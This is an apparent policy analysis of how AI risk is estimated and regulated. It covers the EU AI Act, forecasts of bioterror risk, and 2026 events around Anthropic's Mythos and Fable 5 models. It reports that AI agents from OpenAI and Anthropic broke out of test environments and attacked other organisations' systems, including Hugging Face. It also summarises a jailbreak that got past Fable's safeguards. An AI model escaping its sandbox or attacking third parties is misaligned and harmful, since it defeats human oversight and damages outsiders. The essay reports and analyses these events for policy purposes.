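The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models depend on training computation rather than use. Providers must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

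The threshold of 10^25 operations dates from 2023, when EU institutions were negotiating the final text. The European Commission says it is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model of this size cost an estimated tens of millions of euros. The negotiators don't appear to have published any calculation linking 10^25 operations to a chance of harm. The threshold was just low enough to include GPT-4, the leading model at the time.

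So the evidence for the figure concerned which models existed and what they cost to train. If the negotiators had thought a catastrophe ten times less likely, they would have had no obvious reason to choose a different number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examined the subject in more detail for the Commission's research centre about two years after the negotiations, and proposed regular reviews to keep such thresholds effective.

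In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He thought many companies, probably including Mistral in France, had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, while very few had spent the $100 million that 10^26 operations would cost. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for models above a computing threshold raised the same concern in July 2025. They wrote on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they had assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but that estimates suggested hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

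The threshold can also miss capable models. A Commission spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold, but that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less computation. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can designate individual models as posing systemic risk. In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

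Raising the threshold to 10^26, as in California, would reduce the number of companies covered, but judging by Kaplan's figures for Claude, it could also exempt some of the most capable models. It would be better to take capabilities into account, as the drafters also suggested.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess those risks but leaves the method largely open. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter resembles providers' own safety frameworks but adds steps and requires signatories to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

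Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as dangers to public health or fundamental rights. It then writes scenarios for each risk, such as criminals using the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

To model a scenario, the company works out how the AI model could lead to the harm. It uses tests of the model, past incidents and other evidence, which can include expert interviews and forecasts of general trends.

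Signatories to the Code must estimate the probability and severity of every risk they identify, but they don't have to use numbers. The Code accepts a single word such as "moderate", a pair of descriptions such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, or a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A company could therefore write "unlikely" whether it believed the chance was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

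The company divides each of the four main risks into measurable tiers, which it must define by the model's capabilities and may also define by risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The company must justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as tests that underestimate the model's capabilities. The Code sets no maximum acceptable probability.

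The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

The Code is more specific about timing. A signatory must estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts. It is a forecast of capability, so a company may have to give dates for when a model will be able to help with a cyberattack, even if it describes the chance of an attack in words.

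Companies' methods must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. This requirement could eventually push companies towards numerical risk estimates. If quantitative models of AI risk become good enough, the AI Office could argue that a one-word estimate no longer meets it. But a company could reasonably reply that the Code lists a one-word estimate as an example of what is acceptable.

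### Who judges the estimates

The company first judges its own estimates, then sends the AI Office a report containing the estimates, the evidence behind them, and the conditions under which its case for proceeding would no longer hold. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company sends a shorter version without delay. The company doesn't need the office's approval before release, so people may already be using the model when officials begin to question an estimate.

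For companies that signed the Code, the Commission focuses on whether they follow it. Companies that did not sign must use other means to show how they comply and may receive more requests for information, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

Checking these reports properly takes specialists, and the AI Office has had too few. The Code's drafters wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups complained that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power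 and test results for itself.

### A quantitative model of AI misuse

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has developed a method that could produce the percentages and euro figures the Code treats as optional. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, designed it for all four of the Code's main risks and tested it most thoroughly on cyberattacks. They divide the possible attacks into scenarios by attacker, target and method. For each scenario, the basic calculation is

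annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attempt succeeds only if all its tactics, such as breaking into a network and then avoiding detection, work. Its chance of success is therefore the product of the chances that each tactic works, given that the earlier ones did.

Murray and colleagues get many of their inputs from experts, because there is little data on harm traceable to AI. They use a version of the Delphi method, as did the 272-person panel described earlier. The experts first estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then estimate how each input would change if a model reached a certain score on a benchmark, such as a set of hacking tasks. For each input, they give a most likely value and a confidence interval. Few people are expert in both AI and cybercrime, so Murray and colleagues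 also explore using language models as estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts.

A computer then draws a random value for each input from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a range of possible damage rather than a single figure.

The detailed cyber results are in a companion paper, but an invented scenario shows how wide the ranges can get. Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, each attempt needs three tactics with success rates of 20, 20 and 25 percent, and a successful attack costs $10 million. Then

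50 × 20 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.25 × $10 million = $100 million a year

The experts might be 90 percent sure that each of the six inputs is right to within a factor of three. If their errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the total is then uncertain by a factor of 3^√6, or about 15, in each direction, which gives a 90 percent range of about $7 million to $1.5 billion. If the experts made the same kind of mistake on every input, the total could be wrong by a factor of 3^6, or 729.

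A regulator that set a limit of $1 billion a year could not be confident that this scenario was below it, even though the central estimate is $100 million. The risk model could still help measure how much AI changes the danger. Suppose the experts expect a new AI model to double the number of attempts and raise the success rate of one tactic from 20 to 40 percent. The estimated damage would quadruple to $400 million. An error in the estimated cost of an attack would change both totals by the same proportion, so the increase would still be fourfold.

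Such a claim can also be tested against later statistics. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, the modelers can review what went wrong. It is much harder to show that a company was wrong to call a risk "moderate". They also argue that numbers would let decision-makers set and enforce limits on risk, as aviation regulators do.

They are more optimistic about the results than I think the method by itself can justify.

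They write that confidence intervals and simulation allow overall conclusions to be reached with high confidence. Simulation carries the experts' stated uncertainty through to the result, but it can't correct for scenarios nobody thought of or for overconfidence shared by all the experts. RAND's doubts about expert surveys also apply here, but less strongly, because the experts answer narrower questions and researchers can check some answers against cybercrime records.

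### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission said beforehand that it would prefer to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and companies discuss how to improve risk assessments.

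The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties, so the 10^25 threshold helped determine who had to answer them. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than thirty recipients and that some covered copyright and transparency.

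By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesperson said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a possibility in extreme cases. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

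Uuk reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January.

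A company could answer all of these questions without giving a probability. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any company has filed a numerical risk estimate, because the full reports are confidential and companies have to publish summaries only where necessary. The AI Office could also have challenged an estimate in a compliance dialogue without the public hearing about it.

An investigation could clarify the standard for risk assessment. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. The Code is broader, since its signatories promise to assess risks throughout development. If the Commission rules that an assessment was inadequate, it will have to explain what the company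 should have done, and could say whether a word such as "unlikely" was enough.

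## Forecasts made for policymakers

Researchers have produced forecasts with officials in mind, which a regulator could consult if a company described a risk only as "unlikely". The most detailed one on AI concerns epidemics. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a July 2025 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, questioned 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the specialists, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

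### The epidemic forecast

Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026. For the scenarios in which AI helped non-experts make a live influenza virus, they also estimated how much safeguards would help. The table gives the median specialist's answers, and the superforecasters' were similar.

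| Scenario | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 | Expected deaths, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 |
| Models match the best of five teams of virologists on a test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 400 |

The last column multiplies each probability by 100,000, the smallest death toll that counts, so the real expectation would be higher.

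The Virology Capabilities Test, in the second row, has questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants thought no model would match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, then compared OpenAI's o3 model with virologists and found that o3 had already matched them in April 2025. Models had probably also reached another of the 13 levels, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

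The 0.3 percent baseline was therefore out of date when the institute published it. Take an expert who gave both median answers. Let q be the chance this expert gave to a model passing the test by early 2026, and r the risk if none did. Then

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r can't be negative, q can be at most 0.3/1.5, or 20 percent. An expert who thought a model was that unlikely to have passed, and then learned that one had, should have raised their estimate most of the way from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, unless other news was reassuring. An official who quotes 0.3 percent as the current risk is using an estimate that assumed the models probably hadn't passed.

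### Why a conditional forecast is easier to act on

A p(doom) is an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, usually given without an explanation of what would make one more likely or what would prevent it. The epidemic forecast includes a trigger (a test result), a harm (100,000 deaths in a year) and a remedy (safeguards and screening). An agency could write a rule in advance that makes screening compulsory once any model passes the test.

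A government could also compare the benefit of safeguards with their cost. In the influenza scenario, safeguards cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which would prevent at least 850 expected deaths in the year. US agencies value preventing a death at $13 million, so the reduction is worth about $11 billion. If the experts' figures were ten times too high, it would be worth $1.1 billion. A programme costing $5 billion a year would be justified only at the higher value, so a tenfold change in the estimate could change the decision, which would rarely be true of extinction estimates.

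The forecast's remedy includes more than the institute's headline finding mentions. The headline finding covers measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training) and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. The summary later adds that frontier models would have to be proprietary, so that nobody outside the company could download their weights. That would mean banning open releases of the most capable models. Such a ban is far more controversial than screening DNA orders, and it couldn't undo the release of models that people have already downloaded.

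Readers could also easily compare the wrong figures. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports the rise to 1.5 percent and then the fall to 0.4 percent, but the summary shows that the 0.4 percent comes from the influenza scenario, where the risk without safeguards was 1.25 percent.

A harder problem is that conditional forecasts can reflect correlation rather than cause and effect. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of forecasters who might expect a weak economy if the Democrats win, but only because a weak economy helps the Democrats win. Similarly, if models pass a virology test by early 2026, AI is advancing quickly in general, and some of the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent may reflect that. A company that stopped its model from passing the test, for instance by removing virology papers from its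 training data, might not bring the risk back to 0.3 percent.

The test may also be a weak guide to what an attacker could do. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a paper on how far such tests are from an estimate of real risk. Stephen Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. The experts' own answers are another reason to worry about this. They put the risk slightly higher when a model passed a written test than when half of non-experts could actually make influenza virus, although making the virus is much closer to an attack. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that these figures are not accurate to the nearest quarter of a percent.

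### From test results to expected deaths

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to fill in the steps between a test result and an epidemic. The report covers only a lone attacker or very small group that engineers a virus. Its model has six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make the virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the share of attacks that would cause an epidemic, and the number of people who would die.

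Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI enabled another 10 percent of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates of the yearly chance were lower, at 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

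These estimates and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's all imply that AI would multiply the risk by five to seven. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the institute helped to run Righetti's review, so the results aren't fully independent. The level of risk is much less certain than how much AI would multiply it. Righetti's 90 percent range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to 13 percent a year.

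Righetti also compares the results with scales that officials and companies already use. The increase would move this kind of attack into a more serious category on Britain's National Risk Register. The institute's figures would have the same effect, because a rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent a year raises the likelihood score by one band, whether officials measure the risk over one, two or five years. This may be the most practical result in either study for a British official, because the register already rates this kind of attack.

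The comparison with OpenAI's framework is weaker. OpenAI defines severe harm by how bad the harm would be if it happened, but Righetti applies the definition to an expected toll, arguing that 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, worth about $100 billion, would meet it. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic that takes off is 2.5 million deaths, which OpenAI would count as severe however improbable the epidemic was.

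### Screening rules before and after the forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary mentions no government document, rule or company decision that used the epidemic forecast, but it was published with the study, when there had been little chance for anyone to use the forecast. The dates of the main biosecurity decisions are more informative, and they make it unlikely that the forecast prompted any of them.

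President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already called for screening of DNA orders, and in April 2024 the White House published a screening framework for purchases made with federal research money. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework. The same month, Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards against biological weapons, citing its own tests. Officials and companies may have seen early results from the study, but they had been discussing both DNA screening and AI safeguards long before the institute estimated their effect.

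About three weeks after the study appeared, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which said that institutions receiving federal research funding should have to buy from suppliers that screen. The forecast came early enough that it could have influenced the plan, but it isn't needed to explain a policy that two administrations had already worked on. The plan is also narrower than the measure the experts assessed, which was a legal duty on all synthesis companies in the major economies. If the estimate of 0.4 percent had guided the plan, the duty would probably have been broader.

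Biosecurity specialists were still asking for stronger defences more than a year later. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called for layered defences before AI's ability to help make bioweapons becomes undeniable. Its argument starts from a demonstration in which scientists used AI to produce new viruses. The Belfer Center at Harvard recommends a central screening system that could detect a customer who splits a dangerous sequence across several orders. A law requiring such screening would be a better place to look for the forecast's influence, particularly if an early draft covered only federal grants and a later one, citing the study, covered every supplier.

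### Who sets the questions

The institute wrote its own questions, as did most other groups that forecast AI risk for governments. In 2023 Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, which had just organised the open letter calling for a pause. The two organisations wrote four scenarios for 2030. With invited experts, they then identified US policies and company agreements that might make the better scenarios more likely, and wrote forecasting questions about those policies and agreements.

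About 20 people took part, and on average only five or six answered each question. For example, they estimated a 51 or 68 percent chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, depending on what the government did about computing hardware. With so few forecasters, one person's change of mind could move the median by several points, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the figures as fully authoritative. The workshop also defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that leads a senior official of a major power to express concern in public. This definition makes the question easy to settle, but it measures how officials react rather than how many people are hurt.

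Metaculus describes the project as support for US policymakers. In its account, it does not name any official who asked for a forecast or any decision that relied on one.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative puts questions to an online crowd. In December 2025 the crowd gave a 7 percent chance that bioengineering would cause a major outbreak among people, animals or crops before 2030. That is a little under 2 percent a year, but for a much broader harm than the one in the epidemic study. The question pages show the crowd's answer but not who asked for it. Several questions are about what governments will do. For example, the crowd gave a 14 percent chance that the United States would introduce new export controls or restrictions aimed at frontier AI development by the end of July 2026. Such a forecast is useful to a company or a foreign government, but less useful to the officials who will make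 the decision.

The Swift Centre, another forecasting group, made five forecasts about AI and ran a competition for policy advice based on them. Entrants used a four-page template like those that civil servants submit to ministers. The competition received 29 entries, including one on preventing deaths from outbreaks linked to language models. The organiser wrote that an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, so a long report on technical risks has little effect. The organiser also argued that most work on AI safety identifies and publicises problems, which are the first two of eight stages in a government decision. The organiser claims to have had much more success by going straight to the sixth stage, where officials set out options for a leader, or even the eighth, where they draft the law.

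This advice is plausible, and it explains why the epidemic study's remedy may be more useful to an official than its baseline. But the Swift Centre names no decision that resulted from the competition. It promised to show the best entries to decision-makers, so here too the forecasters did the work first and then looked for someone to use it.

At a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol that Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu attended, some participants cautioned against basing policy on any single estimate of when AGI will arrive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that many preferred "no-regrets" steps, such as building the government's ability to test models, which would be worthwhile on almost any timetable. Officials who follow that advice have little need for a more precise estimate of AGI's arrival.

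### The intelligence agencies' prediction market

From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network but made little use of it. People in a prediction market trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a $1 contract implies a chance of about 60 percent. This market used points instead of money. Some 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. The agencies also paid for a public forecasting competition, and the winning team's methods, which gave extra weight to superforecasters, were even more accurate.

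Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* to find out why this had so little effect. One estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times in its existence. None knew of a report that had used the competition's polls.

Fifteen of the 25 blamed bureaucratic politics, 14 a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 12 a lack of awareness that the forecasts were accurate. Only two said the tools were hard to use, and only two said people didn't trust an unfamiliar method. Many gave more than one reason. The top two explanations differ by one interview, so their order means little.

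The National Intelligence Council took over the prediction market but later returned it to the agencies' research arm, which decided that running a permanent system was not its job. Funding ended in 2020. Analysts also had reasons to avoid the market. It gave junior and senior analysts' forecasts equal weight, and a number is easier to check afterwards than a careful paragraph. One interviewee thought middle managers would worry that the market "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate".

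Another interviewee said of the lack of interest that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. If that is right, a more accurate forecast usually wouldn't change the decision, even if officials read and believed it.

Most of those who cited a lack of interest thought it could be overcome without changing how all policymakers think, if a senior champion with a budget asked to see the forecasts. One suggested putting some forecasts in the president's daily intelligence briefing, because other offices would then want their work to have the same reach. Sixty percent of interviewees would require analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. A supporter of legal mandates said, "The only stuff that comes out is mandated." Opponents of this requirement feared that analysts would treat it as a formality.

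Samotin and colleagues found most of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, and such people may be quicker to blame the bureaucracy than to conclude that the forecasts answered the wrong questions. Distrust of the method may also matter more than two answers out of 25 suggest. Asked what should accompany a forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted to know how the forecasters had produced it.

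Even so, the result is discouraging for people who forecast AI risk. The intelligence market had government funding, was available on analysts' computers, and had a measurable record on the kind of question it was answering. The epidemic forecast had none of these advantages within government. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a later memo from the Federation of American Scientists, was still urging the office that oversees the agencies to adopt crowd forecasting.

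### How accurate AI forecasts have been

An official could also decline to use AI forecasts because they have often been wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

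| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
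| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The epidemic study's forecast about the virology test belongs on the same list. These five failures aren't independent, because one surprise explains much of each. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last. Todd says many of his forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and that he corrected this by the end of 2025.

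Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd finds no such effect. They were wrong about what AI would be able to do, but that doesn't show they were equally wrong about its consequences. Officials who have learned to expect new abilities sooner than forecasters predict have no comparable reason to multiply the forecasters' estimates of deaths.

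Experience will not soon show which estimate is more accurate. If 2028 passes without a large human-caused epidemic, that would only slightly favour a forecast of 0.3 percent over one of 1.5 percent, because an epidemic was unlikely under both. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 such years for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by twenty to one. Researchers can test some of the intermediate steps much sooner, such as whether untrained people succeed more often at laboratory work with help from AI.

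The record is a good reason to separate the two parts of a forecast. Officials don't need to know when a model will pass a test if they have already decided what to do when it does. In early 2025, a government that trusted the experts' timetable would have thought it had at least five years to prepare a screening law for models that could match the top virologists, when it had a few months at most. A government that had already drafted the law and tied it to the test result could have been wrong about the date with little harm.

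Forecasts are becoming easier to produce. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten AI forecasting systems scored almost the same as ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading models regularly update their estimates. In September, their median estimate was a 0.47 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6 percent chance by 2050. The institute's panel of human experts had estimated 0.3 and 2 percent.

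The models' answers vary less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked many of them AI Impacts' basic extinction question, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. For researchers in the 2023 survey, the middle 90 percent ran from 0 to 70 percent. An official might find the narrower range easier to use, but models trained on much of the same text could easily share mistakes. According to Alexander, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as have the best human forecasters.

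AI forecasts remove one obstacle, since an agency could now get forecasts on its own questions in an afternoon instead of relying on questions that a nonprofit chose. The most useful questions would be conditional, such as how much a screening law would reduce the risk of an epidemic. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models in about late 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers expect this to improve gradually and are preparing a new test.

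## Anthropic's Mythos model and the escaped OpenAI agents, 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration and several members of Congress changed their positions on frontier AI within weeks of two events. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The executive order, the summaries of the two main bills and the sponsors' announcements contain no numerical estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

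| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits access to selected organisations |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary testing before release |
| 4 June | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan publish a draft of the Great American AI Act |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
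| 12 June | The government imposes export controls on both models |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

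### What the tests of Mythos showed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. The maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement. Anthropic gave a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations access to the model so they could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools.

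The count of thousands was Anthropic's own, and the company had a commercial interest in its model looking powerful. But Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, Mythos also finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. No earlier model had finished the attack. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

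A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

The simulated networks had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. To turn "three in ten" into a risk estimate, an analyst would also need the other quantities in SaferAI's calculation.

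### The executive order

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. After the Mythos announcement, senior officials spoke of balancing innovation with safety and considered compulsory licensing of frontier models, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs.

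They settled on something much weaker. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump backed away from an expected order in May because of concerns about regulation. He signed one on 2 June. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to do the following within 60 days:

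- develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack;
- set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a decision for the director of the National Security Agency;
- design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners.

The order adds that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

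The testing scheme covers only hacking, the danger that Mythos had just demonstrated. A model that could help someone start an epidemic would not be "covered" unless it was also good at hacking. If officials had started from risk estimates, such as the previous year's epidemic forecast, they would have had good reason to include biology.

The timing fits the view that Mythos prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, describes ten weeks of work with officials as they developed the order's approach. That work would have started around 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. But Anthropic had already been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. Mythos probably explains the order's timing and its focus on hacking, but officials already had the idea of testing models before release.

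### The export controls on Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards because Anthropic built it for the public. Three days after Anthropic released them, the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

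The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later found that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

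Anthropic wanted the controls lifted, but outsiders can repeat that comparison. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). White House adviser David Sacks described the controls as temporary. He hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

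A weakness of deciding by demonstration is that a model that writes working exploit code looks alarming, especially two months after Mythos, even if it adds little to what attackers can already do. The danger depends on how much more they can do with it than with existing tools. In 2023, Alexander Titus urged senators to ask for the same comparison on biological weapons. In June the government had no published standard for making such comparisons, because the scheme in Trump's order wasn't due until August.

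The administration's poor relationship with Anthropic is another possible explanation. The Defense Department had earlier labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. These disputes may have made the response harsher, but they probably weren't the only cause, since DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

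On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, and on 30 June it withdrew the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means that a product reaches a user or use that the rules are meant to prevent.

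By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined it. That figure measures one safeguard against one technique, so it is of little use for estimating the overall risk from the model. If the rate were exactly 99 percent and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting past the classifier at least once. Anthropic expects that anything they obtained would not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

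Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find the technique.

The Amazon finding would score very low on the scale's first item, based on Anthropic's own tests. The scale doesn't estimate the probability of an attack, though its last two items are relevant to that probability.

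### How Mythos brought Trahan to the Great American AI Act

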